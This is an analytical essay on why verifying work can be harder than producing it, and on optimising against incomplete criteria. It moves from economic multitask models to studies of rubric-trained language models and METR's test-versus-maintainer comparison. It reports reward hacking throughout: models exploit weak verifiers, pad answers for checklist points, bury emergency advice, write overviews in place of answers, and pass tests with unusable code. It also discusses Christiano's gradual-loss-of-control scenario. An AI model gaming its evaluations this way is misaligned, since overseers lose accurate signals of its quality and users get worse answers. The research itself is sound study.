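Vagueness makes H's answers indeterminate in borderline cases, but a verifier can often avoid those cases. A commenter on Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the example of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can do it by making a twelve-inch pile. Checking a pile of 6.000001 inches, though, takes very precise instruments and some philosophical clarification of what "tall" means for a heap of loose grains. The commenter says the customer can just ask for a taller pile.

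Complexity theorists call the corresponding kind of problem a *promise problem*. Some inputs are clear yeses, some are clear nos, and others may be neither. An algorithm solves the problem if it accepts every clear yes and rejects every clear no. It may give any answer on the remaining inputs, because they are promised not to arise. For the sand, suppose piles of at least twelve inches are clear yeses and piles of at most six are clear nos. A tape measure accurate to within an inch is then good enough. If the customer accepts any pile that measures nine inches or more, every twelve-inch pile will pass, and no pile under eight inches will.

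Borderline cases can still arise in delegation, but the supplier can keep the promise by using more sand, and the customer can send back a pile between six and twelve inches tall. That margin allows for both an inaccurate tape measure and the unclear meaning of "tall". It requires only some extra sand and perhaps a second delivery.

This works because everyone agrees that a higher pile is further from the borderline. A contested standard has no such agreed direction. The ministry could ask programme A for a higher rate of early employment, but the official who cares about average earnings would still prefer B, because he never thought A was a borderline case.

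A margin doesn't help either when the criterion leaves out something that matters. Suppose the sand is for a children's sandpit and has broken glass in it. The customer measures the height correctly, finds twelve inches and accepts the pile. A twenty-inch pile would have passed by a wider margin and been just as dangerous, because measuring the height doesn't detect glass.

### Work that the verifier can't follow

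A generator can stay within what it understands, while a verifier has to check whatever it is given. This is why many programmers find it easier to write code than to check someone else's. Wentworth's halting program is an extreme case.

The usual reply is again that a verifier may refuse what it can't follow, or may ask for an explanation. Another commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the example of a number that is the product of two primes. You can make one by multiplying two primes, but to check one from the product alone you generally have to factor it, which can be very hard. If you require the generator to hand over the two primes as well, the check is quick. Similarly, most websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because it is hard to verify that it is harmless. They accept a simpler format such as Markdown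 instead, which makes it much easier to keep posts harmless.

Such a policy will also reject good work. Suppose a verifier receives 100 plans, half of them good. She can follow 60, again half of them good, and rejects the other 40 because she can't follow them. If she judges nine out of ten correctly among those she can follow, she accepts 27 good plans and 3 bad ones. But 20 of the 40 plans she couldn't follow were also good. If an AI system more capable than she is wrote the plans, the ones she can't follow may include those that made the system worth using. Rejecting every option may be acceptable for a shopper choosing a fridge, but if the ministry rejects every proposal, the unemployed people get no training.

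The 3 bad plans are more dangerous, because she believed she understood them. Refusing confusing work doesn't protect her from work that only seems clear. Suppose the generator now searches for plans that look sound to her, so that she catches only half of the bad ones she reads. She still accepts 27 good plans, but also 15 bad ones, more than a third of the plans she accepts.

The main objection to the sand-pile reply in the same discussion is that a generator searching for cases to fool the verifier won't produce a pile that looks borderline. One participant says that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Another reply is that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating to AI requires only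 a meaningful chance of catching each fault. That may be enough when people can survive the faults they miss and stop using a system once they catch a fault in it, but not when one missed fault could be catastrophic.

Defenders of the asymmetry also rely on someone else pointing out the fault. One of them studied entries to a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had shown them where to look. A sceptic answers that people wouldn't know about the tricks they can't recognise, so the lack of known examples proves little. The defender proposes looking for examples in areas where there is a ground truth. If Alice says that a program has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in. She has no such test if she says that a training programme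 is unfair to its poorest entrants, so she has to persuade the same judges whose reliability is in doubt.

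## Why would optimisation move toward what the checklist names?

Suppose the city's checklist for library memos has no item for fairness to the people who use the branch. Training a model on this checklist does not reward fairer memos. It is less obvious why the memos should become *less* fair, since unfair memos don't score any higher. The standard explanation comes from the economics of pay. It assumes that the listed and unlisted qualities compete for something scarce, such as effort, so it applies only when they do.

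### Paying teachers by test scores

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' standardised test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking.

In a simple version of the model, a teacher spends effort t₁ on basic skills and t₂ on higher-order thinking. The school can measure only t₁, with a random error ε, and it pays

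wage = β + α(t₁ + ε),

where β is a fixed salary and α is the rate of the bonus. The teacher's personal cost depends only on total effort, t₁ + t₂. An extra hour therefore costs her the same whichever skill she teaches, but it earns α if she spends it on basic skills and nothing if she spends it on thinking. With any positive bonus, she puts all her effort into basic skills.

The teacher still works without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people on a fixed wage are happy to work up to a point and don't mind how they divide that work, so the school can ask for both kinds of teaching. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of this form has no bonus, even if the measured task is valuable. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why contracts for remodelling a home rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common. Such rewards are common in commercial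 construction, where buyers can specify and monitor the quality of the work.

The conclusion is weaker when the tasks compete less. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the school of a little more effort on each task, and let k be the amount of t₂ that the teacher drops for each unit she adds to t₁. If the measurement error is negligible and she still does some of both, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

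α = B₁ − kB₂.

If the two skills are equally valuable, the bonus should be half what it would be if basic skills were the only task when k is ½, and zero when k is 1. The formula also allows a negative k, which means that teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking. The school should then pay a larger bonus than it would for basic skills alone. Economists call tasks *substitutes* when effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and *complements* when it makes it easier.

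None of this requires cheating. In the model, the teacher's pupils really do get better at basic skills, but they miss out on what she no longer teaches. A teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, did cheat in 1989, when she gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose a writer has ten units of effort to divide between the features of a memo that a checklist lists (a) and those it omits (b). The memo's true value is √a + √b, so the two kinds of feature matter equally, and each extra unit of effort on either kind adds less than the one before. The checklist score is √a.

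| Listed features (a) | Unlisted features (b) | Checklist score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.24 | 3.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The even split in the top row gives the highest possible true value. A writer who cares only about the score moves all ten units to the listed features, as in the second row. The score rises by 41% and the true value falls by 29%.

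A writer who starts with eight of the ten units idle, as in the third row, gets a different result. Putting the idle units into the listed features triples the score and doubles the true value, from 2.00 to 4.00. The true value falls only when no idle units are left and the writer moves the last unit from the unlisted features to the listed ones, which raises the score by 5% and cuts the true value by 21%.

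So two people may both be right if one sees a checklist improve a lazy writer's work and the other sees the same checklist make a hard-working writer's work worse. The score goes up in both cases, so they can't use it to tell which one they are looking at. A memo that scores 2.24 could be worth 4.47 or 3.24.

### From pay to training

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. In training, the score plays the part of the bonus. The scarce resource is computation, since a model has a finite amount of it for each answer. Wang and Huang suppose that a trained model behaves as if it gave each quality i the weight

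λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers that quality, and
(1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

Here wᵢ is how much the designer really cares about the quality, and rᵢ is how much the evaluation rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the score drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's aims. The paper's main theorem is that the model will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation omits, whichever training method the designer uses. (The exception is a quality that deserved no effort anyway.)

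How much this matters depends on λ. In the memo example, with r and w both equal to 1, a λ of 0.5 leads to eight units on the listed features and two on the others. The memo is then worth 4.24, only 5% below the best possible. At a λ of 0.9, the value is 3.46, or 23% below. Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural inevitability", but they prove only that some shortfall from an ideal model with the same computing budget is inevitable. They don't compare the trained model with the same model before training, which may have been much worse at everything. They also assume that the model acts consistently enough for such weights to describe it, and they leave testing the predictions to future experiments.

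They expect the problem to grow as models gain access to more tools, such as a web browser or a payment system. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and each pair that interacts can go wrong in its own way. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of these qualities it covers falls toward zero. This assumes that every interaction needs its own check, but running a finished program on realistic data can test many interactions at once.

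A single overall score prevents the shift toward what the checklist names if it falls by the right amount whenever any quality gets worse. The true value √a + √b is such a score, and a writer who maximised it would choose the even split. Wang and Huang argue that a single number gives feedback on only one dimension, and so throws away nearly all the information about quality. But a score doesn't have to report the qualities separately to prevent the shift. It is hard, though, to find a judge who can produce such a score.

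### How much harm an omission can do

The damage in the memo example is limited because a memo can't score below zero on its unlisted features. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when the damage has no limit. They imagine a person who cares about L attributes of the world but can name only some of them. A robot changes the world on the person's behalf, and it keeps raising a proxy built from the named attributes without taking the rest into account.

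Their result assumes that the person always wants more of each attribute and that all the attributes draw on a shared resource. Formally, the world can only be in states s where C(s) ≤ 0, and C increases whenever any attribute does. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) groups this model with Holmstrom and Milgrom's as models of imperfect rewards.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a named one. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

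The main theorem gives the condition under which an attribute at its minimum is a disaster, which it isn't always. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. (Exactly, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact.) If the condition holds, then for any utility level, fully optimising the proxy will take the person's utility below that level, provided the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

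Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The designer puts only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, which gives a utility of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement equally, utility climbs to 20, where all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14, lower than at the start, by which point diversity and well-being are at 0.

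The theorem is about optimisation carried to its limit with a proxy that never changes. It is most worrying when an omitted attribute can become very bad. The harm from a library memo that ignores fairness is bounded, but the harm from a planning system that ignores flood risk might not be.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is for the robot to leave every unnamed attribute as it is, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. The idle writer would then stop at a = 9 and b = 1, with a memo worth 4.00. This is difficult because someone has to make the robot leave alone many things that nobody has listed.

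The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each step, the person names the attributes that would currently add the most utility per unit of resource. For the memo, the person lists whichever of a and b has had less effort so far, which brings the writer back toward the even split. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this produces steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

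This second remedy assumes that the person can see the whole state of the world and knows which attribute matters most at the moment. The list is short because of the robot's limits, so the person always knows what it leaves out. With an unwritten standard, the person may not know what is missing.

### When the shift should not occur

Optimising for a checklist can also improve the unlisted qualities if they rise together with the listed ones. Suppose each unit of effort on a memo's listed features also counts as half a unit on the unlisted ones, because gathering the cost figures, for example, means talking to the people who use the branch. Putting all ten units into the listed features then gives √10 + √5, or 5.40, the highest value available. If each unit counts as only a fifth of a unit on the unlisted features, optimising the score gives 4.58, and the best possible is 4.74. Wang and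 Huang write that overlap of this kind weakens the distortion without eliminating it. That is true when the overlap is small, but in this example an overlap of a half removes the loss.

The shift also depends on effort being scarce. It may not happen if the writer has idle effort to draw on or can finish the checklist items. For example, one sentence can state the annual cost, and repeating it earns nothing. Suppose the score stops rising once four units of effort have gone into the listed features, leaving the writer with six. A writer who cares even slightly about the rest of the memo will spend them there, and the memo will be worth 4.45, but one who cares only about points may leave them unused. Open-ended items, such as "gives detailed evidence", can keep earning points as the writer puts in more effort.

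Weak optimisation may not go far enough to do harm. If good writers tend to do well both on what the checklist names and on what it leaves out, the higher-scoring of two drafts will usually be the better memo overall. A much longer search can find the unusual memos that score well and omit everything else. Stopping early would help, but the score keeps rising after quality peaks, so somebody needs another measure of quality to know when to stop.

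Finally, an evaluator can penalise omissions without measuring the unlisted features exactly. Suppose an inspector reads one memo in five and gives a score of zero to any with fewer than three units of effort on the unlisted features. A writer who ignores those features now scores 0.8 × 3.16, or 2.53, on average. A writer who spends three units on them does better, scoring √7, or 2.65, every time. The memo's true value is then 4.38, which is 2% below the maximum. Like the employment adviser, the inspector doesn't need a written standard but does have to notice what is missing. If the writer can make an empty memo look thorough, the penalty encourages the writer to do that instead of working on the unlisted features.

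### When a whole society optimises what it measures

Christiano extends the argument from single contracts to society in part one of *What failure looks like* (2019). In his first example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. But nobody can use trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. That requires understanding why a piece of advice would turn out well. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live good lives.

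Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap, because it can search through a huge number of strategies for one that improves the measured result. He expects companies to use profit as the measure of how well they serve consumers, until most of the profit comes from manipulation, extortion and theft. Police forces would reduce complaints, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing the complaints.

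Christiano expects that people really would become richer for a while, much as the idle writer's memo improves at first. They would also notice when a proxy failed and replace it. He thinks these corrections would stop working once the system became too complicated for people to understand. People would then have to find corrections by trial and error too, and judge them by some other easily measured goal. Many organisations that benefited from the existing measures would also resist change. He suspects there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

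This claim needs much more support than the multitask model provides. The model explains why effort moves toward what people measure, but it doesn't show that people will lose the ability to change the measures, or that AI will be much worse than people at pursuing goals that are hard to measure. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* includes that difference between AI and human institutions in the argument it examines. It finds no clear reason to think the outcome is likely enough to worry about, though it calls none of its objections decisive. In a comment on *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020), Donald Hobson worries more about the strength of the optimisation. A system told to reduce crime might begin with education programmes and cutting lead pollution, and he sees no sharp line between these and using nanotechnology to rewire people's brains.

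Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model what happens when work becomes cheap to produce but stays expensive to check. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls with computing power, but the cost of verifying the result stays high because it depends on human time and experience. They point out that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which take seconds to check. On longer tasks, a firm may find it profitable to use output that it can't afford to check. The output meets the measurable targets but violates what people intended, so recorded activity rises and hidden problems accumulate.

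Optimising for what the checklist names can benefit the person doing it partly because the extra work falls on others. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint, argues that productivity studies usually look at the person who uses the AI and miss the judges, teachers, reviewers and colleagues who have to correct the output. A lawyer who produces twice as many filings looks more productive even if the court spends longer reading them. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model differences among users and find that AI can widen the gap in quality between workers who check reliably and workers who don't.

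These are models and arguments, and the more pessimistic conclusions depend on verification staying expensive. Catalini and colleagues describe ways to avoid the outcome. Monitoring tools could summarise what an AI system did in a form experts can follow, and simulated practice could train more experts. Developers could also build systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when oversight fails.

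*LLM verification* (2025) questions the premise more directly. It responds to a prediction that a researcher's reputation will matter more because nobody will have time to read all the papers that AI helps to write. The essay argues that language models improve refereeing as well as writing, and that their advantage may be larger in refereeing. The effort of checking could then fall faster than the effort of writing, even in subjects like economics, where outsiders have found it hard to prove that their work is good. Catalini and colleagues expect AI checkers to create false confidence, because a checker that has learned from the same material as the writer will tend to miss the same things.

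## What happens when AI systems are trained or scored against explicit criteria?

The library memos are a made-up example, but AI developers do train models on checklists, especially for medical and scientific questions. Several teams have measured how this training affects qualities that the list leaves out. If the unlisted qualities compete with the listed ones, as in the multitask model, training on the list should make the unlisted ones worse.

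### What developers gain from a checklist

No program can mark medical advice the way it can mark arithmetic. A common substitute is a *reward model*, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which answer in a pair people would prefer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that reward models need a great many comparisons and tend to favour superficial features such as length and formatting. A checklist is more specific than a reward model, and people can read it. It can help even when a problem has a known answer, because checking the final answer does not test the reasoning behind it, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out.

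Gunjal and colleagues, who work at the AI data company Scale AI, gave each question its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. Few expert-written lists existed, so they had language models write the lists from reference answers. An essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, avoiding a common pitfall 0.9, an important criterion 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was

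reward = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all the criteria).

With three essential criteria worth 1 point each and two optional ones worth 0.3 each, for example, an answer that meets two essential criteria and one optional one scores 2.3 ÷ 3.6, or 0.64. Another version, in which the judge read the whole list and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, did best.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using scores that a judge gave its answers against checklists. They trained it on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 scientific ones. For comparison, they trained the same model on scores the same judge gave without a checklist. The best checklist-trained models scored up to 31% higher than the comparison models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% higher on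 GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

Using a separate list of criteria for each question worked better than using one generic list for all of them. In a further experiment on HealthBench questions, training with lists based on reference answers gave a score of 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% from lists that people wrote. Lists that a language model wrote without seeing a reference answer gave 32.0%, and training with marks given without any list gave 23.9%.

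These gains are probably real, but the HealthBench figures may exaggerate them. GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards during training and also scored the finished models, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would have looked better than it was. The gain was much smaller on the science test, which largely avoids this problem because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

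*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) says that each criterion in a training checklist should be objective and cover a single aspect of quality, because undeserved points often do more harm in reinforcement learning than points wrongly withheld. A language model wrote better criteria when it first saw some sample answers. In early experiments, models trained to complete the checklist sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. In the library case, the model might write that a good memo would state the annual cost and compare alternative sites, without writing the memo.

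### Points for criteria the answer doesn't meet

A checklist score can be too high because the judge credits an answer with something it doesn't contain, or because the list omits something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The team, which includes Gunjal, also works at Scale AI.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of verifier (weak or strong) and subject (medicine or science). The verifier is the AI judge that applies the checklist during training. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, the judge used in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A reference panel of three more advanced models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against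 the same checklists, but its marks were not used in training.

On the untrained model's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% in both subjects. The weak verifier's errors could average out only if they were unrelated to what the model learned to do.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share, by weight, of the verifier's newly credited criteria all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When they repeated the medical run with the weak verifier using models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again rose by about 25 points.

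A rising share could mean that the model was getting worse, or that it had already made the easy improvements, so mistakes made up more of what was left. The totals show that both happened. In the weak medical run, the panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about the middle of training, then slipped to 0.36, while the verifier's score kept rising. On HealthBench, the model improved from 21.4% to 29.3% and then lost about a fifth of that gain. The model trained with the strong verifier finished at 31.6%.

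Mahmoud and colleagues used AI models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by giving two causes when the list required three. In 35%, the verifier credited something that the answer only implied, or a claim that lacked the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, the answer addressed the same topic but didn't provide what the criterion required. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Viswanathan and colleagues recommend that each criterion cover a single aspect, which would presumably prevent many mistakes of the first type.

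The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, and the weak verifier did somewhat worse. Some of the 15–21% that the panel rejected may therefore have deserved credit. The experts marked answers from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison can't show how well the panel judges answers from a model trained to score highly.

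Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without a panel, when to stop training. They had the model write answers with the checklist in its instructions, then calculated how likely the same model would have been to write those answers without the checklist. This likelihood rises as the model learns to do what the checklist asks without being shown it. In all four runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

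The untrained model met about 75% of the medical criteria by weight when it could read them, and 25% when it couldn't. Training with the weak verifier never brought the second figure above 38%. The model seems to have been able to write most of what the lists required, and mainly lacked a way to know which points a given list contained. (A model that can read the criteria can also repeat them back, so 75% may flatter it.)

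### Higher checklist scores, worse answers

With the strong verifier, the training score stayed close to the panel's score, so misapplied criteria were a much smaller problem. Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether the medical answers had improved. The panel compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 questions, once with the checklists and once without. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the checklists, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

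The judges who worked without a checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and each of the three judges separately gave the trained model a lower overall rating.

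Even so, the judges had instructions that named the five qualities in the table and told them to pay special attention to false claims. The instructions also told them to score a long answer with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. Judges with other instructions might have minded the length less. The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss, since a false medical claim is a fault whatever length the reader prefers. Nobody asked patients or doctors which answers they preferred.

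Using the strong verifier more than halved the fall in overall quality in both subjects. In science, the fall shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31, but judges without a checklist still preferred the trained model's answers only 37.6% of the time.

### Criteria of presence and criteria of absence

Mahmoud and colleagues think the lists themselves explain much of the remaining problem. A *presence-based* criterion gives credit for something the answer contains, such as a fact, three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. An *absence-based* criterion requires the answer to be free of something, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule. Across 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions, presence-based criteria had 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones had 8.6%. (The remaining criteria fitted neither group.)

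A doctor writing a list of criteria can name five symptoms that an answer should mention, but can't name every misleading or irrelevant thing it might say. Some lists include the criterion "contains no medically incorrect statements", but this takes much more work to check. A judge can confirm that an answer mentions a symptom by pointing to one sentence, but to confirm that nothing is false, the judge has to go through every claim and know enough medicine to assess each one.

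During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add a sentence about consulting a doctor to almost any answer. But the model also met more of the criteria for specific facts, up from 21.1% to 33.7%, so such boilerplate doesn't explain the whole improvement.

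Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same question from different stages of training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer and to make more claims, including more false ones. The *proportion* of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of these criteria met. The factual correctness scale was based on the number of errors, so a longer answer could score lower even if its claims were just as reliable. The extra false claims are still bad for a patient who acts on one, but they are different from a rise in the model's rate of error per claim.

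This evidence is correlational. The natural test would have been to retrain the model on a more balanced list, which Mahmoud and colleagues didn't do. They do point out that HealthBench's lists are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on absence-based criteria, and that the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench questions. But the model they tested on those questions had still been trained on the lopsided lists, and the judges rated its answers without seeing any list, so the balance of HealthBench's lists can't explain the smaller fall.

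The quality comparisons also come from a 7-billion-parameter model, with one training run for each combination of subject and verifier. The runs with larger models tested only for misapplied criteria. All the reference judges were AI models, so they may miss the same problems the verifiers miss.

### A medical standard kept out of training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the reversal isn't an accident of one training run, because it repeats the experiment with other models and uses three runs for each main result. Both of its medical measures come from HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the criteria used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on held-out criteria that practising clinicians wrote to judge whether a response suits the person asking, for example whether it states an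 emergency referral clearly.

Checklist training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In an 8-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 31.4 to 36.4 and appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained Qwen3-4B replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in the text. In another case, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

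Most published work reports only coverage, so the damage would normally go unnoticed. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong medical run improved steadily on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which they hadn't used in training, yet judges without a checklist preferred the untrained model. Held-out criteria can miss the problem if they share the training list's gaps.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes worse answers getting higher scores mainly to adding up the points. If a list has one essential criterion worth 1.0 and ten optional ones worth 0.3 each, an answer that meets all the optional criteria but not the essential one scores 75%, while an answer that meets only the essential one scores 25%.

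Before training a model, researchers edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by only 0.3. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Training on this reward would do little to discourage a model from omitting the most important advice.

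The training results support this explanation. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1, so length alone wasn't the cause. Grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered about a third of the loss. These results don't rule out Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, since a list can both omit what matters and let easy points make up for missing a hard one.

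In a repeat of the medical runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps. When the researchers instead trained another model to imitate a published set of answers, each the best of six by checklist score, its appropriateness rose to 66.3 and its coverage also rose. Choosing the best of six is weak optimisation, which may explain the difference, but much of the improvement may also come from whatever system wrote the answers.

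All three AI judges measured a loss, but its size varied. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which measured a fall of about 28 points. A second judge, from the same family as the one that had given the training rewards, measured a fall of only 8.2 points, and a third, GPT-5.6-luna, measured 19. On a separate test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts matched physicians' almost as well as physicians' verdicts matched one another's, but no clinicians scored the trained models' answers.

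The results in other subjects were more mixed. Two AI judges compared pairs of answers without seeing a checklist or being told which model had written each one. In medicine, one judge favored the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it decided, and the other in 94%. In writing, both favored the trained model almost every time. Both also favored it in dialogue, one by 76% to 24% and the other by 55% to 45%. In science, one favored the trained model and the other the untrained model.

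A separate appropriateness score applied the same four criteria to every subject. Training raised this score by 16 points in writing but lowered it by 7 in dialogue, 11 in science and 29 in medicine. The researchers don't know why writing improved, but they suggest that the trained model may have worked its extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end. If so, improving the listed qualities may also have improved the unlisted ones. Extra detail may well be welcome in a story, but it gets in the way when a parent asks about a sick baby.

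### Code that passes its tests

In software, the explicit criteria are often automated tests, which a computer applies exactly. The people who maintain the software apply a wider standard when deciding whether to accept a change. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, give or take 19 points. Working code from the AI agents often couldn't be used as it was, because it lacked tests or documentation, broke formatting rules or was hard to read and maintain.

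METR's own staff had judged the code in that study. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them who or what had written each one. The changes were attempts to fix problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 coding tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and said they would accept only 68% of them.

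That 68% shows that expert judgment varies, even about changes that other experts had approved. METR allowed for this by treating 68% as full marks, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score on average, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

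The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke something elsewhere or didn't fix the problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that many rejections were for functional errors like these last two. Unwritten standards of style therefore explain only part of the gap, because the tests also missed functional errors.

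Tests can also reject good work. In one example from OpenAI, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests required a specific function name that the task description didn't call for, so many valid solutions failed. In another post, OpenAI explains that developers often write tests to check one specific change, and such tests can be too strict for other solutions to the same problem. METR's maintainers reviewed some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

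METR's study found a gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates for the same code, but it doesn't show that optimisation caused the gap, since METR didn't train any models on the tests. If optimisation were the cause, the gap should widen as models improve. The acceptance rate did rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but METR calls this weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

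The study also gave each model a single attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the size of the gap may be different for current systems.

### Research judged by the people who asked the question

Open-ended research has no test suite to show whether a question has been answered. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Because there was no test to run, the papers' original authors graded the results.

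The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. We would expect this if AI training has favoured crisp tasks over fuzzy ones. But the research questions may simply have been harder than the engineering, and two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. The graders also had their own answers, which helped them notice what was missing but may have made them less receptive to a different approach.

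## Has the same shift appeared when institutions score people and programmes?

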